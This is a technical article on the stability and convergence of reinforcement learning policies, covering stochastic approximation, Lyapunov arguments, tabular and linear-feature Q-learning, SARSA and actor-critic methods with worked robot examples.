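# Stability and convergence of reinforcement learning policies

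## Reinforcement learning as a system that changes over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm uses a numerical reward to improve a decision rule by trial and error. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and train language models. The decision rule, called the policy, gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Training changes the policy many thousands of times, usually by a little each time. Researchers can therefore study the policy as physicists study a moving system, by asking whether it stops changing, where it settles and how it responds to a disturbance.

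The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a reward for each move, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone.

A delivery robot at the gate of a yard can reach the warehouse door in three moves along a canal path or in six by a road round the back. Its positions are the states and its moves are the actions. The move that reaches the door earns a reward of 10, and every other move earns 0. The return is the total reward of one trip (an episode), with each reward multiplied by a discount factor gamma, here 0.9, once for every move before it. The canal path then has a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and the road has 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. A policy that chooses either route with equal probability has an expected return of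 7.0. Its regret, the expected return of the best policy minus its own, is 1.1.

### Learning values or adjusting the policy

Value-based algorithms estimate the return from each action and then act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest estimate. For the yard, the parameters are a table of these estimates. After each move, the algorithm shifts one entry part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus 0.9 times the best estimate at the next state. Suppose the entries at the gate are 5.8 for the canal and 5.9 for the road, and the entries further along are already correct. The greedy policy takes the road. Such algorithms also make occasional random moves to keep trying alternatives, and one of these sends the robot along the canal. The target is 8.1, so with a step size of 0.1 the canal entry rises by 0.23 to 6.03. This small change is enough to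 make the greedy policy take the canal from then on.

Policy gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of the canal path, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ = 0 is the fair coin. The expected return is 5.9 + 2.2p, and its slope with respect to θ is 2.2p(1 − p), which is 0.55 at θ = 0. A step of 0.1 times that slope moves θ to 0.055 and p from 0.500 to 0.514, a much smaller change than the switch above. The algorithm isn't given the two returns, so it estimates the slope from sampled trips, raising the probability of actions that preceded a high return. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by using a learned value estimate (the critic) to guide changes to a separate policy (the actor).

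### The update and its differential equation

Both families fit one template:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × (average direction + noise)

or, in symbols,

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \alpha_n\,[\,h(\theta_n) + M_{n+1}\,].$$

The average direction h is the expected gap between target and estimate for a value table, and the slope of the expected return for a policy gradient. The noise M is the deviation from that average on a particular move or trip, caused by random actions and random consequences. This template predates reinforcement learning. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced it in 1951 as stochastic approximation, a way to solve equations from noisy measurements.

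Without the noise, the update is Euler's method, which solves the differential equation dθ/dt = h(θ) in short straight steps. Each update advances time in that equation by its step size. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines elapsed time as the running sum of the step sizes and compares the algorithm with the equation on that timescale.

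Shrinking the step size reduces the effect of noise. If the step size at update n is 1/n, one unit of clock time (steps that add up to 1) takes about 17 updates from update 10 and about 1,700 from update 1,000. The average direction contributes over one unit of time in both stretches. The later stretch has more noise terms, but each is far smaller and they partly cancel. If the noise terms are uncorrelated with standard deviation 1, their combined effect has a standard deviation of about 0.25 in the early stretch and about 0.025 in the later one. The parameters therefore follow the differential equation more and more closely. However, if the steps shrink so fast that their sum is finite, the parameters might stop moving before they reach an equilibrium. The classical conditions are therefore that the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum.

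*The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) turned this into a theorem with checkable assumptions. The average direction must change at most in proportion to changes in the parameters. The noise must average zero given everything that came before, and its variance must grow no faster than the square of the parameters' size. Finally, a rescaled version of the equation, which describes motion very far from the origin, must lead back to the origin. Under these assumptions, the parameters stay bounded with probability one, which is usually the hard part to prove. If the equation also has a single equilibrium that attracts every starting point, the parameters converge to it. The standard example is Q-learning with a table, a value-based method.

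Practitioners often keep the step size constant instead of decreasing it, and then the parameters never fully converge. In a linear example from Borkar and Meyn, with noise of standard deviation 1, a step size of 0.1 leaves a typical long-run error of up to 0.23. A step size of 0.01 reduces that to 0.07, but the influence of the starting point then takes ten times as many updates to fade.

### Attractors, basins and cycles

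There is often more than one equilibrium, and an example with one parameter can show the consequences. Suppose the robot faces a pillar and θ sets how far it steers to the side, with negative values to the left, positive values to the right, and zero straight into the pillar. Let the average update direction be h(θ) = θ − θ³.

A fixed point is a value of θ that the average update leaves unchanged. Here the fixed points are the solutions of h(θ) = 0, which are −1, 0 and 1. Zero is unstable because h is positive just above it and negative just below it, so θ moves away from zero on either side. Around 1 the signs are reversed, so θ rises towards 1 from 0.5 and falls towards 1 from 1.5. This makes 1 an attractor, a point that θ moves towards from every nearby start, and −1 is another. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting values that lead to it. The basin of 1 is all the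 positive numbers and the basin of −1 is all the negative numbers, with 0 as the border between them.

This analysis describes the differential equation, and it applies to the algorithm only while the steps are small. With a step size of 1.2, an update from θ = 1.1 lands on about 0.82, which is further from 1 than where it started. Any constant step size above 1 makes θ = 1 repel nearby values instead of attracting them.

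Convergence can be proved without solving the equation by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium. For the pillar, V(θ) = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 works, because its rate of change is −(θ − θ³)², which is negative everywhere except at the three fixed points. When the average direction is the gradient of the expected return, as in exact policy gradient, the negative of the expected return is always a Lyapunov function. Benaim (1996) proved in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations* that the noisy algorithm with shrinking steps converges to one of the fixed points if such a function exists, the parameters stay bounded, and the fixed points are isolated from one another.

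Convergence alone does not determine which stable point θ reaches or how good the policy there is. If the average direction is changed to (1 − θ²)(θ + 0.3), and this is the slope of the return landscape (the expected return as a function of θ), the border moves to −0.3 and the return is 0.4 higher at 1 than at −1. Updates that start anywhere below −0.3 still converge to −1, where the regret stays at 0.4.

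A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that a system repeats and that nearby paths approach. A system with one parameter on a line cannot have one, because the parameter would have to pass the same value in both directions to return, and h allows only one direction at each value. Two parameters are enough. For example, if a point's distance r from the origin of a plane follows dr/dt = r − r³ while the point turns around the origin at a constant rate, its path approaches the circle of radius 1 from every start except the origin. A Lyapunov function that decreases everywhere except at fixed points rules out limit cycles, because a path cannot return to a state after the function has fallen below its value there.

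Benaim identified a case in which the algorithm and the equation behave differently. Suppose the average direction of the updates is clockwise everywhere on a loop except at one point, where it is zero. A solution of the equation stops at that point, but disturbances can keep carrying the algorithm past it forever, even if they fade to zero. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the algorithm eventually follows an actual solution of the equation.

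Noise can also push a parameter across the border between basins. With a step size of 0.1, a noise term of −2 takes the pillar parameter from 0.1 to about −0.09, which is in the other basin. The parameter will not stay on the border. Pemantle (1990) proved in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* that, with steps of order 1/n, a process cannot converge to an unstable point if the noise pushes in enough directions. Crossings become rare late in a run with shrinking steps. *Finite Sample and Large Deviations Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (2024) gives an exponentially small probability of escape from a small neighbourhood of the optimum.

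With a constant step size, the parameters can keep moving from one minimum to another indefinitely. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) studied stochastic gradient descent, which is the same template with the downhill slope of a loss as its average direction. It showed that the expected number of updates before the algorithm reaches the best minimum grows like e^(E/η), where η is the step size and E measures the obstacles in the landscape. Halving the step size thus roughly squares the waiting time. The test landscape had three basins, and 500 runs per step size started near the middle minimum, with the best minimum on one side and a deep trap on the other. The climb out of the trap dominated the average time, even though the direct route to the best minimum never goes near the trap. In the long run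 the parameters concentrate around one state, but *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) found that this state need not be the global optimum.

It is unclear how far these waiting times carry over to reinforcement learning. The 2025 result assumes that noise keeps pushing the system in every direction. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action rarely samples the others, which removes much of the noise and with it the chance of escape.

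### Three meanings of "stable"

People call a policy stable when further updates no longer change it, when its return stays high as updates continue, or when its behaviour withstands disturbance. The robot in the yard can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose the robot trains on calm days until the updates stop changing its policy, which takes the canal path and earns a return of 8.1, the best available. The weather then turns windy, and on each of the two moves beside the water, the wind blows the robot in with probability 0.2. Falling in ends the trip with no reward. The robot now arrives 64% of the time, and its expected return is about 5.2, less than the road would give. The policy was therefore not robust to wind, even though it had settled at a high return.

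A robot that takes the road still gets a return of 5.9 in the same wind. If training has stalled there, the policy is settled and robust, but its return is low. If training is still changing the policy, it is robust for now, but the next update may replace it. If there were a second canal path of the same length, updates could shift probability back and forth between the two paths forever while the return stayed at 8.1. The policy would never settle, and someone who looked only at the return would not notice.

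*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed separate metrics for variability during training and variability of a fixed policy afterwards. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these metrics and uses three measures: the spread of reward over the course of training, the spread between training runs, and the average outcome in a finished policy's worst episodes. A run stuck on the same poor policy from the start would show very little spread over time, so that measure means little without the level of return. The worst episodes also reflect only the conditions in which they were recorded, so episodes from calm days don't show how a policy performs in wind.

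### Learning and acting

The system described so far changes in two ways, on different time scales. In the dynamics of learning, the policy changes from update to update, and in the dynamics of acting, the robot moves from state to state under a fixed policy. Either can settle while the other keeps changing. A walking robot whose training has finished is at a fixed point of learning, but its legs keep repeating a cycle. Conversely, a policy can drift forever between two canal paths while the robot still stops at the same door every time.

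Acting and learning also interact, because acting supplies the data for learning. Successive states in a trip depend on one another, so the noise in the update is correlated, whereas Borkar and Meyn's theorem needs noise that averages zero given the past. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends the boundedness result to data from a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. The parameters then converge to a bounded set that the differential equation maps onto itself, and to a single point if that point attracts solutions from every starting value. Convergence does not guarantee a bounded mean square, however. Borkar and colleagues built an example whose average update direction is −θ and whose noise comes from a queue. The parameter converges to zero with probability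 one, but its mean square across runs grows without limit once the load on the queue passes a threshold.

In Liu and colleagues' setting, the chain that produces the data does not depend on the parameters, but it does when the policy being trained also collects the data. *The Prerequisite Bridge*, a self-published textbook chapter, illustrates this with a recommendation platform where the policy shifts the population of users, which then shifts the policy's updates. In general, an equation for the parameters alone is then incomplete, and the distribution over states must be included as a variable. The common shortcut is to assume that this distribution adjusts much faster than the policy, so that at each moment it has already reached its long-run form. This may be reasonable when updates are small, but it does not supply data that the policy never collects. For example, a robot that always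 takes the road gets no evidence about the canal, so its estimate of the canal's value does not change.

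## Q-learning with a table: one fixed point that attracts every run

Q-learning is the value-based algorithm from the yard example. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his doctoral thesis in 1989. It keeps one estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of a state s and an action a. When the robot takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm changes the entry for that pair and no other:

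$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,].$$

With a step size α of 0.1, this rule moved the canal entry from 5.8 to 6.03. The table converges to the same limit from any starting values if it has a separate entry for every state-action pair, the robot keeps trying all the pairs, and the step sizes are suitable.

### Why there is only one fixed point

Rewards and next states can be random, so the target in square brackets varies from one trial to the next. Its average, as a function of the whole table, is the Bellman optimality operator T:

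$$(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b Q(s',b),$$

where R is the average reward and P the probability of each next state. The table of true returns under the best policy, written Q\*, is a fixed point of T. Each of its entries equals the average reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows.

T has no other fixed point because it is a contraction, a map that brings any two tables closer together by at least a fixed factor. Suppose the entries of two tables, Q and W, differ by at most d. If the best entry at some next state is x in Q, the same action has at least x − d in W, so the best entry there in W is also at least x − d. The same holds with the tables swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most d, and so do their averages over next states. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, and the discount γ reduces the difference to at most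 γd.

Two fixed points a distance d apart would have to satisfy d ≤ 0.9d, which is possible only if d is zero, so T has only one fixed point. Applying T repeatedly converges to that point. Each sweep, meaning one exact application of T to the whole table, reduces the largest error to at most gamma times its previous value. This procedure is called value iteration. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) describes Q-learning as a version of value iteration that works from samples.

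The argument depends on discounting. Suppose the robot can enter a door for a reward of 10 or wait outside for a reward of 0. If gamma is 1, the entry for waiting must equal the larger of the two entries, and any number from 10 upwards satisfies that. If gamma is 0.9, it must equal 0.9 times the larger entry, and only 9 satisfies that. Jaakkola and colleagues cover the undiscounted case by assuming that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

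Borkar and Meyn write the differential equation for Q-learning as dQ/dt = TQ − Q. If the largest error in the table is D, every entry of TQ lies within γD of its true value, so an entry with error D moves toward its true value at a rate of at least (1 − γ)D. The largest error is therefore a Lyapunov function that falls at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t). This rules out limit cycles, and solutions converge to Q\* from every starting table.

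Other measures of error can rise even as the largest error falls. Suppose two states both lead to a third state whose best entry is too high by 1, and every other entry in the table is correct. One sweep can correct that entry but give each of the first two states an error of 0.9. The largest error falls from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean length of the error (the square root of the sum of squares) rises from 1 to 1.27. For this reason, *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) could not simply apply the classical convergence theorems, which use smooth Lyapunov functions such as the Euclidean length.

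### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q\* with probability one under these conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, the table has one entry per pair, the rewards are bounded and gamma is below 1.
- The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum.

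Q-learning learns the values of the best policy even when the data come from a poor one. For example, a robot that moves at random forever still learns these values.

Their proof turns the record of past moves into a card game. Each card lists the state, action, reward, next state and step size of one move. To play an action from a state, the player goes down the deck to the first card that matches both and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward and continues from the next state with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial table entry, and the game ends. The best expected return in this game is exactly the current Q-learning entry. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real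 environment, so its best returns approach Q\*.

Tsitsiklis's proof shows more directly why the order of updates doesn't matter. Suppose every error eventually stays below some bound D. Each target is then within γD of the truth on average, and further updates pull each entry into that narrower range, apart from noise that averages out. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% allowance for noise, the next bound is 0.99D, and the argument repeats. Since the bound applies to each entry separately, the robot can update entries in any order and at irregular intervals. However, Borkar and Meyn's version, which updates one entry at a time, requires that each entry receive at least some fixed share of the updates in the long run.

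Each condition rules out a particular failure. If the robot in the yard never makes a random move, it stays on the road whenever the table's entry for the canal is below the road's 5.9. This creates a range of fixed points, each with a regret of 2.2. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out more generally that purely greedy learning may not reach the optimum, although they also list practical successes with it, including a backgammon program.

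If the step sizes have a finite sum, table entries can stop short of their correct values. For example, the last move to the warehouse door always earns 10. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, an entry for that move that starts at 0 approaches 5 instead of 10.

The condition on the squares deals with noise. Suppose an action always ends the trip, earning 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. With a constant step size of 0.1, its table entry keeps fluctuating around the true value of 8 with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If another action always earns 7.5, the greedy policy will keep switching between the two for as long as the robot tries both. In a yard where every move has a fixed result, there is no such noise, and the table would converge with a constant step size too.

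The convergence guarantee also depends on the table having a separate entry for each state-action pair. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations of the values.

Even when all the conditions hold, convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose a robot at a charging point receives a reward of 1 per move forever, so the true value is 10 at gamma 0.9, and its table entry starts at 0. With step sizes of 1/n, the entry needs about five trillion updates to come within 0.5 of the true value. With step sizes of 1/n^0.6, it needs fewer than 600. Both schedules satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the 1/n steps add up so slowly that the error falls only as n^(−0.1). The original theorem doesn't bound the error after a finite number of updates. Qu and Wierman (2020) give such a bound for updates along a single trajectory in *Finite-Time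 Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*.

### The greedy policy settles before the values

A greedy policy depends only on which entry is largest in each state, so it can be optimal while the values are still wrong. The action gap is the smallest difference, over all states, between the true values of the best and second-best actions. If every entry is off by less than half this gap, the errors in any two entries add up to less than the gap, so the best action still has the largest entry in every state.

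If gamma is 0.9, the initial error is 10 and the gap is 1, the largest error after k exact sweeps is at most 10 × 0.9^k. This bound is 0.52 after 28 sweeps and 0.47 after 29, which is less than half the gap, so the greedy policy is certain to be optimal from sweep 29 onwards. The values may need 66 sweeps to come within 0.01 of their true values. With a gap of 0.1, the policy guarantee would take 51 sweeps instead of 29, and with the original gap and a gamma of 0.99 it would take 299.

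These figures are worst-case guarantees. If every entry is 10 too high, for example, the actions are already in the right order and the greedy policy is optimal from the start.

The same argument applies to Q-learning from samples. With probability one, the error eventually stays below half the gap, so the greedy policy changes only finitely many times in a run. An observer can't tell from the table alone when the last change has happened, because both the error and the gap depend on the unknown Q\*.

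Ties, such as the one between the two equal canal paths, are an exception, because the order of the tied estimates may keep changing as they converge. Once the errors are below half the gap between the best actions and the next best, the greedy policy always has the highest return.

### SARSA and the cost of exploring

A robot whose greedy policy is optimal still makes random moves for as long as it explores. Q-learning ignores their cost, because its target assumes the best next action whatever the robot actually does. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, instead uses the entry for the next action that the robot really takes:

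$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,].$$

The limit of SARSA therefore depends on how the robot explores. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA converges to Q\*, and the robot's behaviour to an optimal policy, if exploration never stops but the policy becomes greedy in the limit. The result still requires the earlier conditions on the table and the step sizes. For example, the robot can explore with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. These probabilities shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, so the robot tries every action infinitely often. The proof treats the difference between SARSA's target and Q-learning's as an extra error that fades as exploration does, and the contraction then brings the table's values to Q\*.

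If exploration continues at a fixed level, SARSA can converge to a different fixed point. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action leads towards a state where a wrong move brings a large penalty. Without exploration, that action is worth 75.8 and the safer action 74.9. If the agent explores half of the time, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the safer action becomes the better one.

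Singh and colleagues' theorem for this case covers policies that assign fixed probabilities to the best-ranked action, the second-best and so on. A weighted average of the ranked entries replaces the maximum in the operator. If no entry changes by more than d, the average doesn't either, so the contraction argument still gives a single fixed point. Ranking actions by their values at that fixed point is the best choice for a robot that has to explore at that rate. The theorem doesn't cover Boltzmann exploration with a fixed parameter, a common rule in which the probabilities depend on the sizes of the estimates as well as their order. Singh and colleagues also point out that, because the step sizes shrink, in the limit the robot continues to explore but can no longer learn from what it finds.

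### Actor-critic methods: an attracting set instead of a point

In an actor-critic method, the policy has its own parameters, and the contraction argument covers only the critic because the actor's updates are not a contraction in general. For a fixed policy, the critic's update averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum, and a critic with a table still has a single attracting fixed point. Borkar and Meyn analyse a version in which the actor's steps become negligible compared with the critic's, so the policy hardly changes while the critic settles.

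In the preprint *Global attractors and fast-slow reduction for finite-state actor-critic mean dynamics*, Prytula (2026) obtains a weaker guarantee for the policy, the critic and the distribution over states together. The distribution always sums to one, and a regularisation term shrinks the critic's parameters when they grow large. Each policy parameter θ stays between −R and R because its rate of change contains the factor R² − θ², which is zero at both ends. Prytula proves that all paths of the average dynamics then approach one bounded set. That set may contain several equilibria, paths between them or cycles, so the theorem does not determine where a given run will end or how much reward it will earn.

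Some of these equilibria result from the limits on θ. At θ = R the factor is zero, so θ stays there even if the policy gradient points back inside the limits.

Prytula's example has two states with two actions each. In each state, only one action gives a reward, which is 1 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. With R set to 1, three computed paths all converge to θ ≈ 0.59, where the policy chooses the rewarded action about 76% of the time. A larger θ would earn more reward, but the update also favours randomness in the policy, which keeps θ lower. The equations also have equilibria at the limits, θ = −1 and θ = 1. Both are unstable, so a path that starts slightly inside the limits moves away from them. Strictly speaking, they still belong to the attracting set, which Prytula describes as numerically a single point.

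The preprint also bounds the error from treating the state distribution as if it had already adjusted to the current policy. The bound assumes that, under any policy, the system jumps from every other state to one particular state at no less than some minimum rate. After a brief initial period, the error over any fixed stretch of time is at most proportional to the ratio of the distribution's time scale to the policy's.

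Prytula checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. But the model is considerably simplified, because its critic fits immediate rewards instead of discounted returns and its updates contain no noise.

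## Q-learning with linear features: good, bad and oscillating outcomes

A table of values is impractical for a robot with a camera or a game with billions of positions. The simplest alternative describes each state-action pair by a short list of numbers, its features φ(s, a), and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(s, a). The weights θ are now the parameters, and Q-learning changes each weight in proportion to its feature:

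$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b \theta\cdot\phi(s',b) - \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)\,]\,\phi(s,a).$$

Tabular Q-learning is the special case of linear features in which each state-action pair has its own feature. Function approximation uses fewer features than pairs, so one update changes many estimates, and the contraction argument for tables no longer applies. The parameters can grow without limit. Even when they stay bounded, learning may settle on a good policy, settle on a bad one or switch between policies forever.

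### Estimates that grow without limit

Suppose two states have features 1 and 2 and share a single weight w, so their estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. The first state leads to the second, and the algorithm updates only the first. The target is 2γw and the current estimate is w, so each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 11,500 times its initial value. The weight grows because each update moves the target almost twice as far as it moves the first state's estimate.

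Researchers call the combination behind this failure the deadly triad. Its parts are function approximation, bootstrapping (computing targets from the algorithm's own estimates) and off-policy data, which means updating states in different proportions from those that the evaluated policy would produce. In this example, taking away any one of them is enough to stop the growth:

- With a table, the second state's entry stays where it is, and the first converges to 0.99 times that entry.
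- If the target is the return that actually follows, which is 0, each update multiplies w by 0.9.
- Suppose the second state leads back to the first and the algorithm updates both in turn, as on-policy data would require. The second update multiplies w by 0.798, so each pair of updates shrinks w by about 12%.

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995. Several outer states lead to a central state, which leads to itself, and every reward is again 0. A robot that followed this policy would spend nearly all its time in the central state, but the updates are spread equally over all states, and the weights diverge. The features can represent the true values exactly, so the divergence isn't due to their being too crude.

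A step size that is too large can also cause divergence, even without off-policy data. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a single state that leads to itself, with a feature of 10, a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. Each update multiplies the weight by −4. Any step size below 0.2 would prevent this, whereas no positive step size helps in the example with w and 2w.

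Features also change what a fixed point is. The targets are usually not a weighted sum of the features, so the algorithm can at best reach parameters that stay the same when refitted to the targets computed from them. The fit is by least squares, with each state-action pair weighted by its share of the data. Parameters with this property solve the projected Bellman equation. Lee and Lim note that this equation may have no solution or several.

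Even when the solution is unique, one algorithm may converge to it while another diverges. In a second example from Lee and Lim, average Q-learning updates reach the solution in one step, but repeatedly computing the full least-squares fit multiplies the error by about −4 each time.

### Three outcomes from one start

The next problem has two states, two actions (A and B) and a discount of 0.9.

| State and action | Reward | Probability that state 1 is next | Features |
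|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A | −0.031 | 0.380 | 1.919, 0.112 |
| 1, B | 0.785 | 0.124 | 2.581, −0.659 |
| 2, A | −0.282 | 0.786 | 1.912, 1.679 |
| 2, B | −0.418 | 0.426 | 1.560, −0.168 |

Up to rounding, the first feature of each pair is its true return under the best policy, so the parameters (1, 0) represent the optimal values exactly. The best policy, BA, takes B in state 1 and A in state 2, and its return from state 1 is 2.58. The robot explores with the ε-greedy rule, which picks an action at random with probability ε (here 0.05) and otherwise takes the greedy action.

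Three simulated runs started from the same parameters, with step sizes of 2/n. One settled on BA, another settled on a suboptimal policy, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies. The average direction of the updates explains all three outcomes.

The first step is to divide the parameter plane into greedy regions, each containing all the parameters that share a greedy policy. The greedy action is B in state 1 when 0.662θ₁ > 0.771θ₂, and A in state 2 when 0.352θ₁ + 1.847θ₂ > 0. The boundaries of these conditions are two lines through the origin, which cut the plane into four wedges, one for each policy.

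Within a wedge the policy doesn't change, so each pair has a fixed share in the long-run data, and the maximum in the target always selects the same actions. The average direction is then linear in the parameters:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = b - G\theta.$$

Here b is the average of reward times features, and G is a matrix that depends on the features, the transition probabilities and the policy. In the BB wedge, for example, b is (0.225, −0.130), and G has the rows (0.649, −0.130) and (−0.208, 0.140). Setting the direction to zero gives the point (0.23, −0.59), where this flow would come to rest. The same calculation for all four wedges gives:

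| Greedy policy | Return from state 1 | Rest point of the flow | Wedge that contains the rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA | 2.58 | (1.00, 0.00) | BA |
| BB | 0.39 | (0.23, −0.59) | BB |
| AA | −1.34 | (−0.61, −0.14) | AB |
| AB | −2.38 | (−1.18, 0.69) | AA |

BA and BB each have their rest point in their own wedge, so both rest points are attractors. The first updates are large, so a few random moves can determine which basin a run ends up in.

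BB persists because the data it produces rarely include the action it wrongly ranks lower. At its rest point, the estimates in state 2 are −0.56 for A and 0.46 for B. This ranking is wrong, because taking A once and then returning to BB would earn −0.11, compared with −0.55 for B. But A in state 2 makes up only 1.7% of the data. Updates for this pair push its estimate up, but the far more frequent updates for the other pairs cancel them.

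With a table, the flow also changes direction abruptly between greedy regions, because the policy affects how often each entry is updated. However, the largest error is a Lyapunov function for all the regions. With linear features, no such common function exists in general.

### Flows that meet at a boundary

AA's flow leads into the AB wedge and AB's flow leads back into the AA wedge, so neither policy can last. An ordinary differential equation cannot fully describe the behavior at the boundary between the wedges, because the flow's direction jumps there.

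A one-dimensional example has the same difficulty. Suppose the update direction is +1 when θ is below zero and −1 when it is zero or above. Starting from 0.35 with a step size of 0.1, θ goes to 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and so on, crossing zero at every further update. With shrinking steps, θ converges to zero but can keep crossing it forever. This limit is not a fixed point of the equation, because the direction at zero is −1.

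A differential inclusion solves this by allowing a set of directions instead of a single one. Away from zero, the set contains only the original direction. At zero, it contains every weighted average of +1 and −1, which means every number from −1 to 1. This includes 0, so θ can stay at zero. The weights that make the average 0 are roughly the fractions of time θ spends on each side of zero. If the direction above zero were −3 instead of −1, the weights would be 3/4 on +1 and 1/4 on −3, so θ would spend about three quarters of its time below zero.

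In the plane, the inclusion at a boundary contains every weighted average of the flows on the two sides. If both flows point towards the boundary, the path can't leave it and slides along it. On the boundary between AA and AB, the path slides to the point (−1.07, 0.20), where the flow is (0.150, −0.248) on the AA side and (−0.018, 0.029) on the AB side. These flows point in opposite directions and cancel with weights of about 0.11 and 0.89. The point also attracts nearby paths, so it is a sliding attractor.

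In this third outcome, the parameters converge, but the greedy policy keeps switching between the two worst policies and spends about 89% of the time on the worst one. Someone who watched only the parameters would wrongly conclude that training had finished.

A theorem connects the inclusion to the noisy algorithm. It assumes that the robot can get from every state to every other under each ε-greedy policy, that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, and that the step sizes satisfy the classical conditions. Under these assumptions, in every run where the parameters stay bounded, they converge to a connected set. From each point in this set, some solution of the inclusion stays in the set forever, and any two points in the set can be joined by following solutions with arbitrarily small jumps in between. The set can be a rest point or a sliding attractor, and the theorem doesn't exclude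 cycles.

Q-learning can fail only one of the requirements, that the parameters stay bounded. They stay bounded with probability one if xᵀGx is positive for every policy's matrix G and every nonzero vector x, because the updates then pull very large parameters back towards the origin. In the example with w and 2w, G is the single number 1 − 2γ = −0.98, so the condition fails. In the two-state problem with ε = 0.05, the condition holds for all four policies, so every run stays bounded.

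In the two-state problem, whether the optimal point (1, 0) is an attractor depends on how much the robot explores. It is still an attractor at ε = 0.8, but would not be if the robot moved entirely at random. An error in the direction (1, 0.19) would then grow exponentially without leaving the BA wedge, so the estimates would diverge even though the greedy policy was optimal throughout. Q-learning with a table would learn the optimal values from the same random moves.

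### When every run finds the worst policy

Q-learning can stay bounded and converge but still produce a bad policy. In another two-state, two-action problem, with a discount of 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the best policy is AA, with returns of −0.34 from state 1 and 0.72 from state 2. The worst is BA, with returns of −4.36 and −1.86. The condition on G holds for all four policies, and their rest points all lie in the wedge of BA, so every run converges to BA whatever its starting parameters.

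The features explain why. They can represent the best policy, since AA is greedy for parameters in a narrow wedge, but every point in that wedge gives negative estimates for both actions in state 2, where the true returns are 0.72 and 0.61. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to match the sizes of the returns, and with these features a better match leads out of the wedge. The policy depends on the ranking of the actions, which enters the update only indirectly.

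Neither more training nor a different random seed would help in this problem. But in the earlier problem, one could run the algorithm several times and keep the policy with the highest measured return.

### SARSA stays bounded but can chatter

SARSA's target uses the robot's actual next action, so the target and the data come from the same policy, which removes the off-policy part of the triad. With linear features and ε-greedy exploration, xᵀGx is then always positive. Geoffrey Gordon proved in 2000 that SARSA converges to a bounded region, but *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) notes that the region may be large.

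Gordon had already shown in 1996 why it need not converge to a point. In Gordon's example, a robot chooses between an upper route that gives a reward of 2 and a lower route that gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. The features give the middle of both routes one shared estimate. With ε = 0.2, a robot that prefers the upper route takes it 90% of the time, and the shared estimate averages 1.9. If the robot prefers the lower route, the average is 1.1.

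At first, the estimates for both routes follow the shared estimate, so they approach the same number and noise determines which is larger. Once the lower route has the larger estimate, the shared estimate falls. The lower route's own estimate falls fastest because the robot now updates it most often, so the upper route's estimate becomes the larger one again. The features have removed the difference between 2 and 1 that should have determined the robot's choice.

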